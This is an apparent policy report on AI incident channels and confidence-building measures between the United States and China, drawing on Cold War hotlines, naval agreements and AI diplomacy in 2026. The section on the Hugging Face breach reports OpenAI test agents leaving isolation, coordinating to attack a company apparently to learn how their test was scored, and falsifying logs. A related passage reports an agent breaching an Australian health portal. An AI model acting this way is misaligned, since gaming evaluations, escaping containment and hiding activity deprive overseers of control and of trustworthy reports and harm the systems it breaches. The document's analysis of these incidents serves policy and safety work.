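The hotline that opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963 was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone people often imagine. Written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour to check that the link worked. The tests were necessary because the cable was sometimes cut, once by a bulldozer in Denmark and once by a farmer's plough in Finland.

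The line's first major test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the scene. Soviet ships were nearby and could have taken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. His message was an incident notice in the modern sense, because it disclosed a minor military movement to prevent a serious misunderstanding. The Soviets could check it by watching the aircraft.

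Leaders also used the hotline, with mixed results, during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Cyprus crisis of 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In October 1973 American forces went on higher alert despite the hotline, after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to Egypt. In 1979 Brezhnev used the line to reply to a protest from President Carter and falsely claimed that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, which Carter publicly denied.

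The closest precedent for an AI channel is a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to exchange notices about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled their notices of missile launches. The Obama administration used this system in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia denied any interference. A notice can explain an accident, but it helps much less when one side believes the other acted on purpose.

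A notice can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway and feared it was an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, apparently for the first time. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. An AI channel would face the same problem if a foreign ministry received a notice but the technicians watching the hospital's network did not.

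### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed near the aircraft carrier *Essex* after a low pass, killing everyone on the bomber.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required ships shadowing others to keep a safe distance, and it banned simulated attacks, such as pointing guns at a passing ship. Each navy agreed to give three to five days' warning of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two navies exchanged reports through their attachés and discussed them at a yearly meeting away from the press, where officers could admit a mistake without causing a diplomatic dispute.

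By commonly cited American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to roughly 40 a year after the agreement. The fall can't all be credited to the agreement, because both governments were trying to improve relations at the time, and President Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first nuclear arms limits the day after the naval agreement. The counts also depend on what officers considered serious enough to report. Nobody counted incidents between similar rival navies without an agreement, so there is nothing to compare the fall with.

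Two facts suggest that the agreement itself still helped prevent incidents. It banned the specific manoeuvres that caused collisions, and the navies kept holding most of their yearly meetings after relations worsened in 1979, which a general improvement in relations would not explain. But the agreement could not prevent incidents that a government wanted. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea, because Moscow disputed their right to sail through its territorial waters.

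In their CNAS report on AI and stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on naval incident agreements. It would set expectations for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave around each other and around crewed ones, and would give states a way to deal with incidents. Captains who meet at sea can talk by radio and use their judgement, but an autonomous boat may have no captain to call. Its owner therefore has to build the rules into its software before it sails, and other navies need to know those rules.

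Rules can be exploited once they are known. If every navy knows that an autonomous patrol boat turns away at 500 metres, a hostile captain can use that to steer it. States would therefore probably publish rules about safe distances and warning signals, which protect both sides, but keep secret when their vessels may fire. The model also fits boats better than software. A patrol boat has a position and usually a flag, but an agent found in a hospital's network may leave no sign of which country it came from, so for software agents a way for states to ask each other questions matters more than rules of conduct.

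### When nobody answers

The American and Chinese armed forces have had a version of the naval system since January 1998, when their defence ministers signed an agreement on maritime consultation. World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤 磋商海空相遇準則* (2026) describes it as their first military confidence-building mechanism, with an annual meeting of senior officers and working groups below them. It did not help much on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours without getting an answer, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

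The governments added a direct telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but the main problem was getting Beijing to take calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia policy, said that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Washington had used it. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

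These failures have different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had decided what had happened and what to say. A duty officer with permission to acknowledge messages without commenting on them would remedy that. In 2023 Beijing made a political decision not to talk, which different staffing would not have changed. China also suspended several military channels, including the maritime consultations, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China, and so may encourage them to take more risks there.

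That objection is weaker for AI. American ships choose to sail close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave, so it has some reason to keep the encounters risky. But neither government wants a runaway AI agent in its hospitals, and developers in either country could release one, so both countries gain equally from prompt notice by the other.

The military channels were working again by late 2026. China and the United States held a crisis communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). World Journal reports that participants in the Washington meeting also discussed adding new channels. Regular meetings keep people acquainted and procedures current, but whether anyone would answer in a crisis, particularly when relations are bad, remains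 untested.

### US–China diplomacy on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and China objected to American restrictions on its technology companies. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

The most specific commitment of this period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments announced that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not mention the systems that warn of incoming missiles, so a human decision based on a faulty AI warning would still comply. It also provides no way to check compliance. Neither side had to give up anything it was known to want, which probably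 explains why they could agree on it when the Geneva talks had achieved so little.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of their three meetings that year. The AI talks restarted in September as part of trade negotiations in New York, where China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a dialogue on AI. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first within the trade mechanism. Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

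The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the statement from China's State Council, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The American text promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI incidents" instead, although the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The difference is probably only verbal, since the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But a literal reader could take the American term to exclude failures of ordinary systems, so the channel's procedures will need a shared definition.

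Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and set out a fuller agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the governments to agree which model behaviour counts as a severe loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a side fails to report. It also argued that without notices there would be no record of cases to show how the risks are changing.

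The last item on its list, consequences for not reporting, would be the hardest to agree on. A penalty for late notices might encourage a government that had missed the deadline to hide the incident. The 1972 naval agreement worked without penalties because each navy expected the other to respond in kind to courtesy or harassment.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and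 said AI must always remain under human control.

Bessent gave a stronger account the next day, describing an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the meeting. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer to treat the military understanding as Bessent's description of a conversation than as an agreed rule.

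The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for November. There appears to be no public report that the round took place or produced anything. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, so the lack of reports does not mean the dialogue has failed. On the public record, however, the incident channel is still only an agreement to set one up, with no published definition, deadline or contact office.

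Expectations for the meeting were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA the realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

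The AI dialogue benefits from being housed in the trade talks because Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' confidence, so they can get decisions made. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too, as the quarrel over Taiwan interrupted the military talks in 2022. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. On 16 November Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The presidents still met three days later and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. A working incident channel would be more secure if a technical office ran it every day and the trade negotiators only supervised it.

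### The breach of Hugging Face

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show what such an office would have to handle. In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

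OpenAI's incident report and Fortune's coverage give the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood publish their reports |

For at least four days, then, the victim knew about the attack while the company responsible did not know that its own agents had carried it out. Nobody could have sent a notice that correctly identified the source before 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the target had been a Chinese government network, Beijing would have spent that week looking for a culprit, and hundreds of agents working together from American systems would have looked very much like a state operation.

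A channel used only to admit responsibility would have been useless that week, but one also used to ask questions could have helped. Chinese officials could have sent Washington the addresses behind the intrusion and asked whether any American developer was running agents from them. The US government could have asked a handful of companies, and OpenAI might have checked its logs days earlier. Washington could also have said immediately that it had ordered no such operation and was investigating. Beijing would not have had to believe this, but it could have checked the statement against later evidence.

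The governments agreed on their channel only in September, so no notice was due in July. Whether one would be due today depends on which of the proposed thresholds they adopt:

| Proposed trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access in the United States or China | Met | Not met |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not met | Unclear |
| A model escapes or acts out of control | Met | Probably met, if events in other countries count |
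| Nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure is affected | Not met | Probably not met |

An incident inside one country can affect the other. Hugging Face hosts models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and a hacker with enough access could alter files that companies around the world download. A short notice from Washington on whether the agents had touched those files would have been useful to Beijing. Washington would have risked very little by sending it, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

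### The Australian health portal

The other intrusion involved a foreign government. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which held information on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Neither report says when the break-in happened, when OpenAI discovered it or who told the Australian government, so it is unclear from them whether any notice was prompt.

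The public facts strongly support a notice to Australia. An American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system that contained health data. Australian officials were unlikely to suspect an attack by Washington, an ally, but they still needed to know quickly which records the agent had reached and whether it was still active. An agreement that covers only incidents in the United States and China would not have entitled China to a notice of this incident.

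If the same agent had entered a Chinese health portal, whether and when the US had to notify China would have depended on the threshold. Triolo's trigger would have required a notice as soon as the US government learned of the intrusion. Under a test of serious harm, officials might have waited to find out whether the agent had copied or damaged any records, which could have taken weeks. For intrusions into government systems, access alone is the better trigger, because the victim has to decide how to respond long before anyone has measured the harm.

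The Australian case also shows that any arrangement between two governments leaves a gap, because agents can reach computers anywhere. Yuyuan Tantian argues that more countries should have a voice in talks on AI. A large forum would be slow to negotiate, but Washington and Beijing could agree on a notice form and later open it to other governments with little change. Until then, a country in Australia's position depends on the developer or the developer's government choosing to notify it.

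## Transparency, shared testing and declarations on military use

Besides notifying rivals after an incident, governments and developers can tell them beforehand what an AI system is for, how its developer has tested it and what limits its military users accept.

### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on measures of this kind. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published the results. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, the participants proposed the following:

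| Measure | Information shared | Recipient | Misreading it can prevent | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Intended uses, known limits, results of safety tests | Anyone, if the developer publishes the card | Taking a malfunction for an order | Weaknesses and a rough idea of capability |
| Content provenance | Which tool made a file and what edits followed | Anyone who receives the file | Taking a forged speech for a real one | The file's history and the tools behind it |
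| Joint red-teaming | Failures that testers can provoke | The other testers | Thinking a system safer or more dangerous than it is | Methods of attack and unrepaired flaws |
| Table-top exercises | How officials would respond to an invented crisis | The other players | Taking a standard response for an escalation | Decision procedures and perhaps red lines |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Test questions and examples of requests that a model should refuse | Other developers | Assuming that a rival ignores a danger | Hints about which knowledge is dangerous |

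None of the paper's named authors worked for a Chinese organisation. The list therefore reflects what Western specialists thought useful, and the Chinese government may rank the measures differently.

A system card describes an AI system without giving outsiders access to it. It is most useful to rivals after an accident, when another government is trying to work out whether a person or a machine was responsible. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. Specialists argued over whether it had chosen its own targets. A public description of what the drone could do without an operator would have narrowed that argument, although it could not have shown which mode the operator used.

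Shoker and colleagues want cards for military systems to also cover overreliance, operators' tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian but kept quiet because he thought the cruiser's Aegis system was better at identifying aircraft than he was. A government that knows how often operators defer to a system has more reason to consider whether an attack was a mistake before assuming it was intentional.

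Outsiders can rarely check system cards. Developers often test a base model and then release a version with extra safety training, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. A state might also exaggerate a system's abilities to frighten a rival or understate them to hide an advantage. Even an honest card can be harmful if it includes capability scores, since in some race models, rivals take more risks when they learn that their capabilities are close. A government can reveal less by publishing its procedures instead, such as the minimum performance it demands of a system or the office that approves new weapons. The US Defense Department's public directive on autonomous weapons already includes some of this information.

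### Proving where a message came from

In March 2022 a fake video circulated in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Content provenance, which attaches a record of origin to a file, can expose such forgeries. A standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, lets software attach a cryptographic record of the tool that made the file and of later edits. If someone then changes the file, the record no longer matches it.

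A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In text, for example, the model inserts sequences of words that would otherwise be unlikely. Watermarks can be easy to defeat. Paraphrasing can remove them from text, and ordinary JPEG compression removes some of them from images. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine video to make it look AI-generated.

Labelling AI-generated content does little against a hostile state, because a forger like the one behind the Zelensky video would not label a fake. Signing genuine messages is more promising. If a defence ministry digitally signs every video it releases, an unsigned video of its minister announcing an attack gives other governments a reason to call before they react. A government can do this alone and give away almost nothing. Signing can't help when a state wants its part in an operation to stay unclear, and Shoker and colleagues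 note that states often choose technologies because others cannot trace their use.

### Testing and rehearsing together

In red-teaming, experts try to make a system fail or do something dangerous. Governments already hold joint exercises of this kind in cybersecurity. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended the 2022 round of Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre hosts. Red-teaming an AI model often means finding out what it can do. This requires little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats and military officers could take part and see the risks for themselves.

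Allies can share the flaws they find, but rivals could use them to attack each other's systems. Rivals could avoid this risk by testing a model that anyone can download and that neither side uses in its armed forces. Each side would learn how the other tests without exposing anything secret.

Table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, can be run without an AI model. American and Chinese participants could discuss what each would do if an AI agent disabled a port, and learn, for example, that one side always puts certain units on alert after a cyberattack. Retired officials and academics could play first, because their answers do not commit a government. Players may hide their real plans, and the workshop's participants warned that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.

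Developers can also share datasets of dangerous requests that a model should refuse. If two companies test with the same questions about biological weapons, "passed" means the same thing for both. Small companies would gain most, since they cannot afford large teams of outside experts. US export rules restrict some technical information about weapons even when the purpose is safety, so many companies test only with information the rules do not cover. Shoker and colleagues suggest starting soon, with information that is public but hard to find, because sharing will become riskier if models begin to discover new dangerous compounds.

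The workshop offered few reasons for states to take part. One idea was to give countries access to shared testing facilities and data if they accept monitoring. That might attract smaller countries, but the United States and China already have plenty of both.

### What governments told UNIDIR

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN body, took similar ideas to governments. Its 2024 report by Puscas, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, divides these measures into actions to take, such as exchanging information or naming a contact office, and actions to avoid, such as using AI for a particular military purpose. In May 2024 UNIDIR discussed a list of measures with delegates from all the UN's regional groups.

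Several delegates preferred a worldwide process, arguing that malicious groups would move to countries without rules and that standards agreed in small groups would be very hard to spread later. Others pointed out that regional measures had worked well in cybersecurity and that rivals had traditionally agreed on confidence-building measures. Some delegates also worried that AI has no agreed definition, but states have adopted measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

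The delegates scored each proposal from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for expected impact. These are some of the average scores:

| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice on testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
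| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable proposal requires little of a government beyond writing a document. Delegates expected the most from principles for high-risk uses, which would involve a political commitment, but found them somewhat less acceptable. Military talks rated well on both measures, probably because they address a serious danger without requiring any promises. The differences are small, and Puscas cautions that a larger group of states might have answered differently.

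Puscas concluded that states want to continue the discussion but disagree on how far to commit and what is politically feasible. Delegates gave safety talks between national experts a higher score than a new expert group, so the group's low score does not mean that they rejected its subject. Small delegations already struggle to staff forums. On this evidence, a government that wants quick progress should add AI to existing meetings.

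### The record of comparable exchanges

States have exchanged declarations about other dangerous technologies for decades. It is easy to check whether they filed the declarations they promised, but full compliance does not show that any of them became less likely to fight.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. The reporting forms now cover research centres, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. For about three decades, fewer than half of members submitted them in a typical year. The share rose from roughly 40 per cent in the early 2010s to a little over half in the early 2020s. Some governments lack trained staff, but Puscas describes unwillingness as the bigger and more persistent problem.

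Declarations can also be false. The Soviet Union began filing them in 1987 while it was running an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Counting declarations would have placed it among the cooperative members. A hurried official may also make an honest mistake that contradicts public information, creating the suspicion that the exchange is meant to remove. Biologists have complained that the forms lag behind their science, and forms about AI models would go out of date much faster.

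The Vienna Document requires more of the states of Europe, North America and Central Asia. Since 1990 they have exchanged yearly data on their armed forces, announced large exercises and accepted a limited number of inspections. The 2011 version requires 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. Since the 1999 version, each state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops every three years.

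Members followed the routine parts for most of three decades, but Russia found ways around the thresholds. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments believed the real number was much higher. Members also do not have to give advance notice of exercises that come as a surprise to the troops taking part, and Russia held many of these.

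In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities to ask why Russia had gathered more than 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not explain within the required 48 hours and did not attend the meeting Ukraine then requested. It invaded on 24 February. The document helps a state prove that an exercise is only an exercise, but Russia was preparing to attack. The procedure put Russia's refusal on the public record, although satellite images and intelligence had already revealed the troops.

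The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and expanded them in 2016. Members name contact offices, exchange lists of technical terms and send experts to at least three meetings a year. Nearly all have named a contact, and the OSCE regularly checks whether the contacts answer. Participation is therefore much better than under the Biological Weapons Convention.

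Serious cyberattacks still continued. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. As Russia began its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems across Europe. Both attacks were deliberate, so a better list of contacts would not have prevented them.

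The cyber measures may still have prevented some misunderstandings, though such cases would rarely become public. The best evidence of an effect is a case where a disclosure answered a specific worry, as President Johnson's message about American aircraft did in 1967. Researchers could look for similar cases in the records of the OSCE's contact offices.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also made joint statements about how their armed forces should use AI. In February 2023, the United States proposed its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command, and states should minimise unintended bias and accidents. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces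 the text with a commentary. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

The other main series of statements comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. China endorsed only the first of these documents, and the United States endorsed the first two:

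| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number had reached 40 when RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, published its assessment later that month. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45, including Pakistan but not India, Israel or Russia. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their systems thoroughly and to share information about national oversight when their security interests allow it. RSIS doubts there will be another summit and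 argues that any future one should do more than produce documents.

United Nations resolutions on military AI win larger majorities, but the most important military powers are often in the minority. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved one in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against. A year later the full Assembly adopted a similar text by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. This time the United States joined Russia in voting no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats objected to the text as a step towards global governance of the technology. China neither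 opposed the 2025 text nor abstained.

The Assembly also demanded human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had agreed with China in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the UN text covers whole systems, including the communications links and software that inform that decision, which may be why a government could support the 2024 agreement and oppose the UN text.

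The 2025 resolution on military AI led to a meeting of states and non-governmental organisations in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Separate talks on autonomous weapons have been under way for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 their members agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The 128 countries in those talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

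### Whether anyone can check the declarations

In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space suggested that states should say, for every confidence-building measure, who will carry it out and when, who can confirm that they have done so, and what would count as proof. The military AI declarations mostly do not meet this standard. They let each government decide what testing is thorough enough, and they give no outside body the right to examine a weapon.

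Verification is difficult partly for technical reasons. Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements, such as neutron readings that distinguished a banned missile from a similar permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable measurement can establish in advance that an AI system will behave safely. A software update can also change a weapon the day after an inspection.

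Outsiders can check whether a government has published its rules for approving weapons, named the responsible office or sent officers to a joint exercise. These facts are little guide to how a drone will behave in battle, but they do show whether a government has done the minimum, such as setting up an approval procedure, which any careful review of weapons requires. Future declarations would be more useful if they asked states to submit such documents by a fixed date and provided for a public list of those that had. The list would embarrass states that had not, which is a weak penalty but the only one available for a voluntary promise.

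### Joint and parallel testing

Governments that trust each other already test AI models together. In late 2024 the American and British safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of safety institutes. In its first exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on one of Meta's models, and small differences in set-up affected the results. Two governments could therefore honestly reach different conclusions about the same model, so they have good reason to compare their methods before their results.

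China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but was not a founding member of the network. Chinese research organisations set up their own counterpart to the safety institutes in early 2025. Bessent expects the United States and China to compare testing methods, which would be a modest start, well short of testing a model together.

Each side can also test the other's models without permission, but this is easier for the American side. Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download, which makes it easier to assess them independently, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. The best American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China, so Chinese testers depend heavily on what the companies publish. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from an exchange of test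 results. American officials may refuse an exchange for that reason, or ask for information about China's unreleased models in return.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks at home because its own security requires it, and the two would exchange information that helps both do this better. American researchers have more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. China has four years' experience making companies register and test their models. Neither country would have to copy the other's laws or sign a binding agreement.

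Such exchanges do not require trust. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a danger seriously, American specialists can ask which tests China uses and what happens when a model fails them. The detail of the answers would help them judge whether the Chinese side understands the problem. Sheehan admits that understanding does not guarantee action. But without any information, each government is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

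The main objection to sharing safety knowledge is that it can also make a rival's models more capable. Shoker and colleagues treated safety and performance research as separate enough for developers to share the first and withhold the second. Sheehan is more cautious because learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it. He would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, so experts would have to judge each technique separately. When the experts disagree, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing without sharing technical details.

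Parallel work suits dangers that a country would want to reduce whatever its rival did, such as a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. It does much less to reduce the temptation to rush, because a government can fully understand a risk and still fear coming second. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough. He also opposes loosening American chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety work, because he thinks work done as a reluctant concession would be half-hearted.

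### What experts expect to work

Outside testing and incident reporting have wide support among specialists. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts judged each measure against four dangers: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological or nuclear weapons, and discrimination. The figures below give the lowest and highest agreement across the four:

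| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts also put third-party audits among the ten measures they would combine. In written comments, many compared incident reporting to the system in aviation, and several wanted reports to include near misses. One warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people who read them. Some pointed out that audits have no standard methods and that auditors must be independent of the companies they examine.

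The percentages measure opinion, and the study did not observe whether any audit or report had prevented harm. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people and a quarter replied. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of those who answered, so the sample leans towards academics and non-profit staff, who may worry more about AI. The survey also asked respondents to assume that national law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The United States and China have no common regulator, so the same experts might expect much less from a voluntary exchange between the two governments.

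## Restraint by AI companies

An AI company can slow down without waiting for governments to agree on anything. How much others can rely on this depends on what makes the company stop, who decides when it may start again, and whether anyone outside can tell. Company restraint takes four forms:

| Form | What starts it | What ends it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | The company's own decision, often after an incident | The company decides that it has fixed the problem | Usually only the company |
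| Threshold pause | A model reaches a level of danger that the company set in advance | Safeguards reach the level that the company's policy requires | Anyone with access to the test results and safeguards |
| Conditional promise | A stated danger or event, if rivals' positions meet a stated condition | The danger passes, or the condition no longer holds | Someone who also knows where the rivals stand |
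| Coordinated slowdown | An agreement between companies, or a rule that binds them all | A date or safety standard in the agreement | Inspectors with access to every participant |

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter has no measurable test for which projects qualify or how close they must be. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore show that the conditions for the promise had been met.

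### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a threshold pause, under which Anthropic would stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

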